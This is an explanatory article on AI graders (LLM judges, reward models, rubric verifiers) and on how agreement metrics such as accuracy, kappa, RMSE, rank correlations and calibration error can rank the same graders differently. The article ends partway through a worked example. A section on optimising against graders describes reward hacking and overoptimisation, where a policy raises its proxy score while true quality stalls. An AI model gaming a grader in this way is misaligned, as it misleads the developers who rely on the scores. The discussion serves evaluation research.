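# How the choice of agreement metric changes which AI graders look trustworthy

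## What is an AI grader, and how is one checked?

An AI grader is an AI system that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use graders because human raters are slow and expensive, and because training a model can require far more scored answers than experts could read. The scores help companies decide which model to release, and during training they affect what a model learns to do.

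Graders make mistakes, so developers usually check one before relying on it. They compare its scores with verdicts they trust more and summarize the comparison with an agreement metric. One common metric is how often the grader and the trusted verdict fall on the same side of a pass mark, another is the typical gap between their scores, and others measure only whether the two put answers in the same order. Because these metrics measure different things, they can rank the same graders differently. The question is which metric people should use to decide which grader to trust for a given use.

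### Three kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess an answer or choose between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, reprints a judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt contains a user's question, two answers, and instructions to write a short explanation, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a one-letter verdict: A if the first answer is better, B if the second is, or C for a tie. Other judges read one answer at a time and return a yes or no about some property, such as toxicity, or a rating from 1 to 5.

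A reward model returns a bare number. Engineers usually build one by attaching a small extra layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer people preferred. In the standard recipe, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the scores r of answers A and B imply a probability that people prefer A:

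P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. Adding a different constant for each prompt would not change them either, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

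Skywork, a developer of open reward models, gives an example with a school arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits them equally among herself and her two siblings. One answer correctly gives each person 3 apples. The other leaves Jane out of the split and gives 4.5. Skywork's larger model scores these answers 0.5625 and −8.5, and its smaller model scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both models score the right answer higher, but a score of 0.5625 means very little on its own, because on the smaller model's scale it would fall between the right answer and the wrong one. The models also differ in implied confidence. By the formula above, the larger model's gap corresponds to odds of about 8,600 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and the smaller model's gap to odds of 8.6 billion to 1.

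The third kind of grader, a rubric verifier, marks each criterion in a written list (the rubric) as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in its grading instructions. The prompt asks how to reduce electricity use at home, and the criterion is "suggests practical ways to reduce electricity use". If the answer recommends LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, the verifier should return a one-sentence explanation and the value "true". If the answer recommends leaving all the lights on overnight, it should return "false".

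*RubricArmor* (2026) turns these marks into a score with the simplest rule, the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula lets each criterion carry a weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. An answer earns the absolute value of the weight for every good criterion it meets and every bad one it avoids, and dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, with weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault in the third scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

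The boundaries between these kinds are loose. Most rubric verifiers are themselves prompted language models, and Lambert files LLM judges under "generative reward modeling".

### How developers check a grader

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to check a grader. An evaluator collects a sample of outputs from the system under study. Several people rate each output, and the grader rates the same outputs under the same instructions. The evaluator merges the human ratings into one reference label per output, often called a gold label, and then calculates how well the grader's ratings agree with those labels. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists the statistics typically used in this last step: accuracy, precision, recall, F1, Cohen's kappa and one or more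 rank correlations.

Such a check can be quite small. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used 40 mathematics questions with a model's responses. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test each rated 16 items, and three language models rated all 40. The researchers then computed Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, over all pairings of a student's judgment with a model's.

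Reward models are usually tested differently, because their scores have no fixed scale to compare with a human rating. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page describes a benchmark of 1,824 items that checks whether a reward model ranks the intended best response above the alternatives. The reference label for each item identifies that best response.

An agreement score also needs a baseline. Two doctors grading the same answer will sometimes disagree, so a grader can't reasonably be expected to match both perfectly. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, compares two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, on 82,500 matched rubric decisions. It uses the agreement between the two groups as the baseline for the automated judge.

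### Where reference labels come from

People supply many reference labels, but expert time is expensive, so researchers often use labels from a stronger AI model instead. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a lightweight verifier trained with rewards for matching the labels of a "teacher" model. Other researchers use a panel of models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their graders against three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) so that the result would depend less on any one model's quirks.

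The reference labels depend on the rule used to merge verdicts, whether those verdicts come from people or models. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error as present only if both human annotators flagged it independently, which gives a deliberately conservative reference. Mahmoud and colleagues used a majority vote of their panel to choose between candidate verifiers, but required all three models to reject a criterion when counting wrongly credited criteria during training. If a verifier marks a criterion as met and the panel splits two to one against it, the verifier has made a false positive (given credit that the reference rejects) under the majority rule but not under the unanimity rule.

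None of these references is ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues say so about their panel, which they tested against pass/fail labels from medical and science experts. The panel's three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on met criteria with its performance on unmet ones. These scores are within the range of agreement between human raters on two expert benchmarks, but the panel members still differ from the experts on many criteria. The paper also concedes that the panel and the graders it checks may share blind spots. If a grader and its reference both accept a confident but false claim, the comparison records agreement.

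A different weakness of human labels is that some items may have no single right answer. Guerdan and colleagues point out that whether a comment is toxic can depend on cultural context, and that people can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. A rater who thinks "yes" and "no" are both defensible still has to pick one, and the merged label doesn't show that doubt. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise call the assumption of reliable human labels "tenuous" for the subjective, open-ended tasks where LLM judges are most common.

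### Four uses that ask different things

The simplest use of an AI grader is estimating a pass rate. A developer who wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable has the grader mark a large batch, then counts the passes. Individual mistakes matter little here if they cancel out. If the grader wrongly passes 10 out of 100 answers and wrongly fails another 10, the pass rate is still exactly right. A content filter using the same verdicts would make 20 bad decisions, which is why Guerdan and colleagues measure the two uses separately.

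A grader can also rank systems, for instance by their average scores or by how often one beats another. A uniform bias doesn't affect this ranking, since adding half a point to every score leaves the order unchanged. But adding half a point only to answers with long bulleted lists can change the ranking, because it favors systems that write more of them. A uniform bias does matter when estimating the pass rate, because an extra half point for every answer could push many bad answers over the pass mark.

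Picking the best of several answers is a narrower task, because all the candidates respond to the same prompt and only the grader's top choice counts. The grader can confuse fourth place with fifth, or fail to recognize that one prompt was harder than another, without changing the result.

Finally, the grader can supply the reward for training. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics perform the same task, scoring the quality of an output, and that the research communities behind them have mostly ignored each other. The use still matters because, unlike a grader that only monitors a model, one that trains it changes the outputs it will have to score next. Rubrics have extended this kind of training to open-ended tasks with no answer key, but with what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls "a strong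 dependency on the quality of the verifier".

### Optimising against a grader

Picking answers and training both push outputs towards higher scores. The simpler method is best-of-n, in which a model draws n answers to a prompt, the grader scores each one, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The model does not change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Raising n applies more optimisation because the system has more answers to choose from.

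Policy gradient methods change the model. In this setting the model in training goes by the name of the policy, and each round of training runs roughly as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The grader scores them.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. With the four scores above the average is 0.425, which leaves +0.275, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.225.
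4. The program adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely, in proportion to the size of the value.
5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the top answer would be chosen whether it scored 0.7 or 70. Policy gradient training also uses the sizes of the scores, so an answer scoring far above average changes the policy more than one scoring slightly above average.

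Most training of this kind on human preferences includes a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting model. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and it equals zero when the two are identical. The quantity that training maximises becomes

score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where λ sets the price. The charge is heaviest when the policy often writes things that the starting model would rarely have written. In the simplest estimate, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs λ × ln 10, or about 2.3λ. A high λ keeps the policy close to home and limits how much it can gain; a low one lets it roam.

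Some notation helps in describing what can go wrong. Let V be the true quality of an output, meaning what people actually want from it, and let U be the proxy score, the number that the grader gives it. The error is X = U − V, so that

U = V + X

This assumes that U and V share a scale, which for a reward model means rescaling the scores first. V also can't be observed directly, so experiments have to use a reference in its place, such as a panel's verdict, and the usual reservations about references apply.

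Suppose one answer has V = 0.8 and X = −0.1, and another has V = 0.4 and X = +0.5. Their proxy scores are 0.7 and 0.9, so best-of-2 keeps the worse answer. Regret is the true quality lost by optimising against the grader instead of taking the best available alternative. Here it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. For a training run, the alternative might be the policy that a better grader would have produced.

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the grader on new prompts as well as old ones, but those higher scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Regret can arise without overoptimisation. If a grader scored answers at random, best-of-n would do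 no better on average than picking one answer at random, however large n became. True quality would not fall as n grew, but the user would still miss the improvement that a good choice could have brought.

The usual agreement numbers describe X on a fixed sample, which evaluators collect before anyone optimises against the grader. Best-of-n and training then select outputs with high U, which can come from a high V or a high X. If large positive errors are rare enough, the sample may contain hardly any of them, and those few will barely change an average over the sample. This is probably acceptable to someone who only wants a pass rate, but it may not be to someone about to train a model on the scores.

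## What does each agreement metric measure, and what does it miss?

An agreement metric takes two values for every output in a sample, the grader's score U and the reference label standing in for V, and reduces them all to one number. You can find out what a metric misses by changing the grader's scores in a simple way, such as adding half a point to each, and recalculating. If the number stays the same, the metric can't detect that kind of fault.

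### Pass/fail agreement

Thresholded accuracy is the share of outputs on which the grader and the reference fall on the same side of a pass mark. Every output lands in one of four boxes, which make up the 2×2 confusion matrix:

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference passes it** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Reference fails it** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

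accuracy = (TP + TN) / N, where N is the number of outputs

Accuracy does not depend on the size of an error. With a pass mark of 0.5, giving 0.51 to an answer worth 0.49 counts as a mistake, but giving 1.0 to an answer worth 0.51 does not.

Accuracy also does not depend on whether mistakes are false positives or false negatives. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 verdicts: 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 30 true negatives. The accuracy is 0.70. Swapping the two error counts turns a lenient grader into a strict one, but accuracy stays at 0.70.

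Precision and recall do change with the swap. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the grader's passes that the reference also passes. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of the reference's passes that the grader also passes. In the example, the swap raises precision from 0.67 to 0.80 and lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.67. But many people combine the two into the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 0.73 either way. F1 also leaves out the true negatives.

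Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a different summary for people who use a grader to compare systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of bad outputs that the grader fails. The argument for it is short. Suppose a share x of a system's outputs are truly good. The grader will pass a share

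y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where TPR is the recall and FPR is the share of bad outputs that it wrongly passes. If two systems differ by Δx in their true pass rates, the grader will show a difference of (TPR − FPR) × Δx. The factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. In the example above it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so a true gap of 10 points between two systems would look like a gap of 4. This assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems, which won't hold if it favours one system's style.

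### Cohen's kappa and agreement by chance

Two raters who pass most answers will often agree even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the accuracy and p_e is the agreement expected if the grader and the reference passed answers independently, each at its usual rate. In the example, the reference passes 50% of answers and the grader passes 60%, so p_e = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40.

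Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. In a second example from Rao and Callison-Burch, only 10 of 100 answers deserve a pass. The grader passes 5 of those 10 and correctly fails the other 90 answers. Its accuracy is 0.95, but a grader that failed every answer would reach 0.90. Kappa is 0.64 for the first grader and 0 for the second.

Swapping the false negatives and false positives in this second example turns a grader that missed half the good answers into one that finds them all, but half of the answers it passes are bad. Accuracy, F1 and kappa stay the same. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.97, because the five false negatives were half of the 10 good answers, while the five false positives are a small share of the 95 bad ones. Balanced accuracy therefore gives the higher score to the grader that passes more bad answers, which is the wrong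 ranking for someone who is more worried about false credit.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy also rank two real judges at Meta differently. On 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety policy, the first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The first has lower accuracy (0.85 against 0.90) but higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues call the first judge better. That follows for comparing violation rates between models, but a team that has to investigate every alarm might prefer the second.

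Kappa partly hides differences in strictness between raters, which are one of the things an evaluator wants to measure, because it calculates p_e from each rater's own pass rate. For this reason, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched to Scott's pi in *Judging the Judges*. Pi calculates chance agreement from the pooled pass rate of both raters. In the first example the pooled rate is 55%, which gives a pi of 0.39, compared with a kappa of 0.40. The choice between the two rarely matters much, but correcting for chance can make a large difference. When Thakur and colleagues had language models mark trivia answers, Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of verdicts but had a pi of only 0.59.

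*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that accuracy, F1 and correlation have no universal threshold above which a grader can replace a person. It proposes leaving out one human annotator at a time and testing whether the grader or the omitted annotator better represents the remaining annotators.

### The size of the errors

When the grader and reference both give numbers on the same scale, an evaluator can measure the gap directly. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is

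RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (U_i − V_i)² )

The quantity under the root splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If a grader overrates one answer by 2 points and another by 4, its average error, or bias, is 3 and the variance of its errors is 1. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 9 + 1 = 10. Separating the two is useful because they need different fixes. Subtracting 3 from every score would remove the bias but leave the variance unchanged. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) proves the identity without any assumption about how the data arose, and expands the variance into var(U) + var(V) − 2 cov(U, V). It also cautions that a large bias term describes the gap between two models without explaining why either acquired its bias.

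Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. A grader that is exactly right on 99 outputs and wrong by 10 on the last has an RMSE of 1, the same as a grader that is wrong by 1 on all 100. The mean absolute error, which doesn't square errors, is 0.1 for the first grader and 1 for the second. Neither metric shows whether a grader scored too high or too low. On pass/fail verdicts every error has size 1, so the mean squared error and the mean absolute error both equal 1 − accuracy.

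*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these metrics for GPT-5.4-mini, which marked 45 solutions to German law problems on a 100-point scale. Compared with the average of three human reviewers, its average error was −0.01 points, so it had practically no bias. But its mean absolute error was 10.8 points, and kappa on the pass/fail decision was 0.60. The human marks for a single solution spanned 23.9 points on average, so an error of 10.8 is less alarming than it looks.

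### Correlation and order

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

r = cov(U, V) / (sd(U) × sd(V))

The covariance uses distances from each average, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviations cancels any stretch, meaning multiplication by a positive number. A grader that gives every output half its true value plus three points has a perfect correlation of 1, and can still be badly wrong about every one of them. *Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (2019) discusses a stricter relative, the concordance correlation coefficient, which falls when scores have the wrong average or the wrong spread:

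ρ_c = 2 cov(U, V) / (var(U) + var(V) + (mean U − mean V)²)

Spearman's rho replaces the scores with their ranks and then calculates Pearson's correlation. Tied outputs share the average of the places they occupy, so if the two lowest scores are equal, both get rank 1.5. Without ties there is a shortcut, where d is the difference between an output's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

Kendall's tau works through every possible pair of outputs. A pair is concordant if the grader and the reference put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, the basic version is

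τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Rho and tau depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms changes neither metric.

A single extreme score can change Pearson's correlation much more than Spearman's. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, drew 200 weakly related points, then added one more, trying thousands of positions for it. The extra point moved Pearson's correlation from 0.231 to anywhere between 0.100 and 0.312, while Spearman's, initially 0.222, stayed between 0.204 and 0.233. An extreme score can also make a grader look better. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, took a small set of noisy scores and added one output that both sides rated 100, far above the rest. Pearson's correlation was then 0.99, while Kendall's tau was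 0.82.

Rank correlations limit the effect of one badly wrong score because an output can only move so many places. Suppose a grader orders 100 outputs perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It then orders 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrongly, so Kendall's tau falls from 1 to 0.96 and Spearman's rho falls to 0.94. Both values are the same whether the grader scored the bad output slightly above the second-place output or a million points above it.

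Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations limit the effect of outliers, which can be a drawback when checking a grader because an outlier may be the fault the evaluator needs to find. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) calls Kendall's tau robust because any one observation has a bounded influence on it, unlike on Pearson's correlation. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) cites earlier work in which Spearman and Kendall held up well when 1% of the data were worst-case outliers, but were appreciably affected at 5%. Statisticians usually welcome this robustness because in most sciences an outlier is probably a measurement error.

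### Five coefficients that become one

On graded scores Pearson, Spearman and Kendall can all give different answers. On pass/fail verdicts they can't. Rao and Callison-Burch show that with only two possible values, these three coefficients (Kendall's in its tie-corrected form, tau-b) are identical to the phi coefficient and to the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

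Spearman's coefficient equals Pearson's here because ranking a list of zeros and ones only replaces them with two other numbers. This shifts and stretches the scale, which doesn't change Pearson's correlation. For Kendall, every concordant pair joins a true positive with a true negative, and every discordant pair joins a false positive with a false negative. The number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs is therefore TP × TN − FP × FN, the numerator of phi, and the correction for ties gives the denominator. The equality holds only if each rater uses both verdicts at least once. Otherwise all five coefficients are undefined.

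In the first example, phi is 1,000 / √6,000,000, or 0.41. Kappa's numerator is twice phi's, but its denominator is also different. The two metrics are equal when the grader's pass rate matches the reference's. As the rates diverge, kappa falls closer to zero than phi, unless both metrics are zero. The pass rates in the first example are 60% and 50%, and kappa is 0.40. In the low-prevalence example, the rates are 5% and 10%, kappa is 0.64, and phi is 0.69. A gap between kappa and phi shows that the pass rates differ but not which is higher, because both metrics stay the same when the false positive and false negative counts are swapped. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise printing the confusion matrix itself.

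They also warn that quoting Pearson, Spearman and Kendall together on binary verdicts makes one piece of evidence look like three. In their survey of 24 papers on LLM judges, the papers that report several correlations mostly calculate them on graded scores, which suggests that this mistake is less common than the warning implies. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, two popular measures of agreement within a panel of judges, can also be nearly redundant. For three judges, 100 items and a kappa of 0.6, they differ by about 0.001.

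### Pairwise accuracy and ties

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the grader orders the same way as the reference. When there are no ties, it carries the same information as Kendall's tau (τ), because it equals (τ + 1)/2. It suits reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

Ties complicate this. Deutsch and colleagues, who work on machine translation at Google, found that expert scores were tied for up to 53% of the pairs in their data, mostly because both translations were free of errors. They count a pair as correct if the grader orders it correctly or correctly calls it a tie:

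pairwise accuracy = (C + pairs tied in both) / (all pairs)

Older versions of Kendall's tau give no credit for recognising a tie. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, six translations have reference scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A grader that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second grader that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gets six wrong, because it separates the four translations that are equally good. Tau-b is almost the same for both graders, at 0.78 and 0.77. A variant that translation researchers used for years skips every pair tied in the reference, and gives the second grader a perfect 1.0. Pairwise accuracy with ties gives the first grader 0.93 and the second 0.60.

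How a metric treats ties can change how graders rank. GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 to score translations, tied about 70% of pairs in the English–German data. It ranked first of 18 graders under tau-b but fifteenth under the older variant, which counts a grader's tie as an error whenever the reference separates the pair.

Counting ties creates the opposite problem for graders that score on a fine scale, because they almost never give two outputs exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and choose the threshold that gives each grader its best result on the test data. GEMBA-GPT-4 came sixth under this rule. The thresholds can transfer poorly to new data, as they did between two years of Chinese–English translations, perhaps because 23% of pairs were tied in one year and 41% in the other. Two scores can also each tie with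 a third without tying with each other. With a threshold of 1.5, for example, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie.

When a grader gives every candidate for a prompt the same score, its correlation on that prompt is undefined. In practice, researchers leave such prompts out of the average, which can remove the hard ones. The translation grader MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 on the 773 source texts where its correlation was defined, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270 on 1,133. But on the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296. Pairwise accuracy with ties avoids this problem because it is always defined.

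### Calibration

A grader that states probabilities is calibrated if they match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a 0.7 chance of being good should be good. Similarly, a grader that gives numerical scores is calibrated if, for every score u, the outputs it scores u have an average true quality of u.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts outputs into bins by stated probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share that turned out to be good, and averages the gaps:

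ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share good in bin b − average probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared error of the probabilities, with y = 1 for a good output and y = 0 for a bad one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A calibrated grader can be useless for telling outputs apart. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to find the wrong answers. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how to game ECE in this way. Replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy reduces the error to zero but removes all information about individual cases.

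A grader can also order answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose 70% of answers are good, and a grader gives every good answer a probability of 0.3 and every bad one 0.2. Every good answer scores above every bad one, but the grader's ECE is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55, which is very poor. Calibration depends on the actual values of the scores, while ordering depends only on which score is higher, so a grader can have either property without the other.

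AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this kind of separation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so random guessing scores 0.5. Applied to good and bad answers, it is 1 for the grader above. Raising every probability by the same amount would not change it.

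The Brier score mixes the two properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it decomposes into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. When all the probabilities in a bin are equal, the split is

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the grader's scores and the success rate in each bin. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates spread around the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on that overall rate. If 70% of answers are good, a grader that always answers 0.7 gets 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A grader that gives good answers 0.3 and bad ones 0.2 gets a worse score, 0.355 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.355, although it separates them perfectly. A developer with some labelled data could repair the second grader by relabelling 0.3 as 1 and 0.2 as 0, but no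 relabelling can help a grader that gives every answer the same number. This is a good reason to report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, as *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) does for models that mark students' answers.

ECE also depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) also describes how overconfidence on one group of cases and underconfidence on another can cancel within a bin, making a system look well calibrated. ECE weights each bin by its size. If 1% of outputs get the highest scores and the grader overstates their chances of being correct by 0.5, the error adds only 0.005 to ECE, even though best-of-n would draw its choices from that bin.

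### What leaves each metric unmoved

In the table below, a stretch multiplies every score by the same positive number, and the pass mark stays fixed while the scores change.

| Metric | Constant offset | Stretch | Any order-preserving change | Swap of false positives and false negatives | One very large error against many small ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded accuracy | Can change | Can change | Can change | Unmoved | Each wrong verdict counts once, whatever the size of the error |
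| Balanced accuracy | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Size has no effect; mistakes on the rarer class weigh more |
| Cohen's kappa | Can change | Can change | Can change | Unmoved | Size has no effect |
| RMSE | Can change | Can change | Can change | Unmoved | Weight grows with the square: one error of 10 equals 100 errors of 1 |
| Pearson | Unmoved | Unmoved | Can change | Unmoved | One extreme score can dominate |
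| Spearman | Unmoved | Unmoved | Unmoved | Unmoved | Capped by how many places an output can move |
| Kendall's tau-b | Unmoved | Unmoved | Unmoved | Unmoved | Capped by how many pairs an output belongs to |
| Pairwise accuracy | Unmoved | Unmoved without a tie threshold | Unmoved without a tie threshold | Unmoved if tied pairs count | Capped by how many pairs an output belongs to |
| ECE | Can change | Can change | Can change | Depends on the probability's meaning | Grows in proportion to size, but can cancel within a bin |
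| Brier score | Can change | Can change | Can change | Unmoved | Grows with the square, up to 1 per output |

The swap column applies to pass/fail verdicts. For ECE, the effect of the swap depends on which number a study uses. Some studies use the grader's confidence that its verdict is right, in which case both kinds of mistake count as wrong verdicts and the swap doesn't change ECE. Others use the grader's probability that the output is good. A false positive at 0.9 and a false negative at 0.1 then fall into different bins, so the swap can change ECE.

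Kappa also has a quadratically weighted version for graded scores. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that it penalizes larger disagreements more heavily, so confusing a 1 with a 5 is worse than confusing a 4 with a 5. Like RMSE, it squares the gap between scores, so it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. An evaluator who worries more about overestimates has to report the two separately.

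### When a grader abstains

Many graders can also answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to handle these verdicts, and apply them to one set of 100 judgments:

| | Grader: met | Grader: unmet | Grader: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: met** | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| **Reference: unmet** | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| **Reference: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Excluding every item on which either side abstained leaves 70 items, with an accuracy of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as "unmet" keeps all 100 items and gives an accuracy of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.39. Treating it as a third verdict gives 0.60 and 0.37.

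Exclusion measures performance only on the items that both sides were willing to judge, so it is weak evidence about the rest if they abstained on the hard ones. Recoding erases the difference between an answer that fails a criterion and one with too little information to tell. Keeping three verdicts preserves that difference but requires deciding whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess" is as bad as confusing it with "unmet". With three verdicts, the five coefficients are also generally no longer identical, because ranks are not a linear function of the three ordered values unless "met" and "unmet" are equally common.

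Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the abstention rate next to the agreement score. A kappa of 0.7 from a grader that skipped 40% of the items isn't comparable with the same kappa from one that skipped 5%. The papers in their survey almost never explained how they had handled skipped items.

### Averaging over a rubric

A rubric produces many verdicts per answer, which an evaluator can combine in three ways. Micro-averaging pools every verdict into one confusion matrix. Macro-averaging calculates the metric for each criterion and then takes the mean. The third way is to turn each answer's verdicts into a single pass or fail and measure agreement on that.

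Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria. Answers meet the first 80% of the time, and the grader's kappa on it is 0.9. Answers meet the second only 5% of the time, and the grader's kappa on it is 0.2. The macro-averaged kappa is 0.55. Rao and Callison-Burch put the pooled kappa near 0.85, but it comes to about 0.89 if the grader's pass rate matches the reference's on each criterion. Either way, the pooled kappa doesn't show that the grader judges the second criterion poorly.

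Pooling can even raise the kappa of a grader that ignores the answers. Suppose a grader guesses at random, passing 80% of answers on the common criterion and 5% on the rare one. Its expected kappa is 0 on each criterion, but its pooled kappa is about 0.58. The pooled calculation uses a single pass rate of 42.5% to work out chance agreement, so the grader gets credit just for passing more answers on the criterion that is met more often.

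The same nesting affects error bars, because one misreading of an answer can produce several wrong verdicts on its criteria. As a result, 1,000 verdicts on 100 answers contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole answers rather than individual verdicts.

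## How can the same graders come out in a different order?

This section uses invented graders that are simple enough for you to work out every figure. This lets you see why the metrics disagree and what happens when each grader has to choose among many answers.

Suppose a model answers one prompt many times, and the true quality V of its answers follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pass mark is 0, so half of the answers deserve to pass. Three graders score them:

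- The noisy grader adds a random error to every answer, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5.
- The lenient grader adds exactly 1 to every answer.
- The rarely wrong grader is exact on 99% of answers and gives the other 1%, chosen at random, 5 points too many.

| Metric | Noisy | Lenient | Rarely wrong | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded accuracy | 85.2% | 65.9% | 99.5% | Rarely wrong, noisy, lenient |
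| RMSE | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Noisy and rarely wrong level, then lenient |
| Pearson | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Lenient, then the other two almost level |
| Spearman | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Lenient, rarely wrong, noisy |
| Pairwise accuracy | 85.2% | 100% | 99.0% | Lenient, rarely wrong, noisy |
| Average calibration gap | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Rarely wrong, noisy, lenient |

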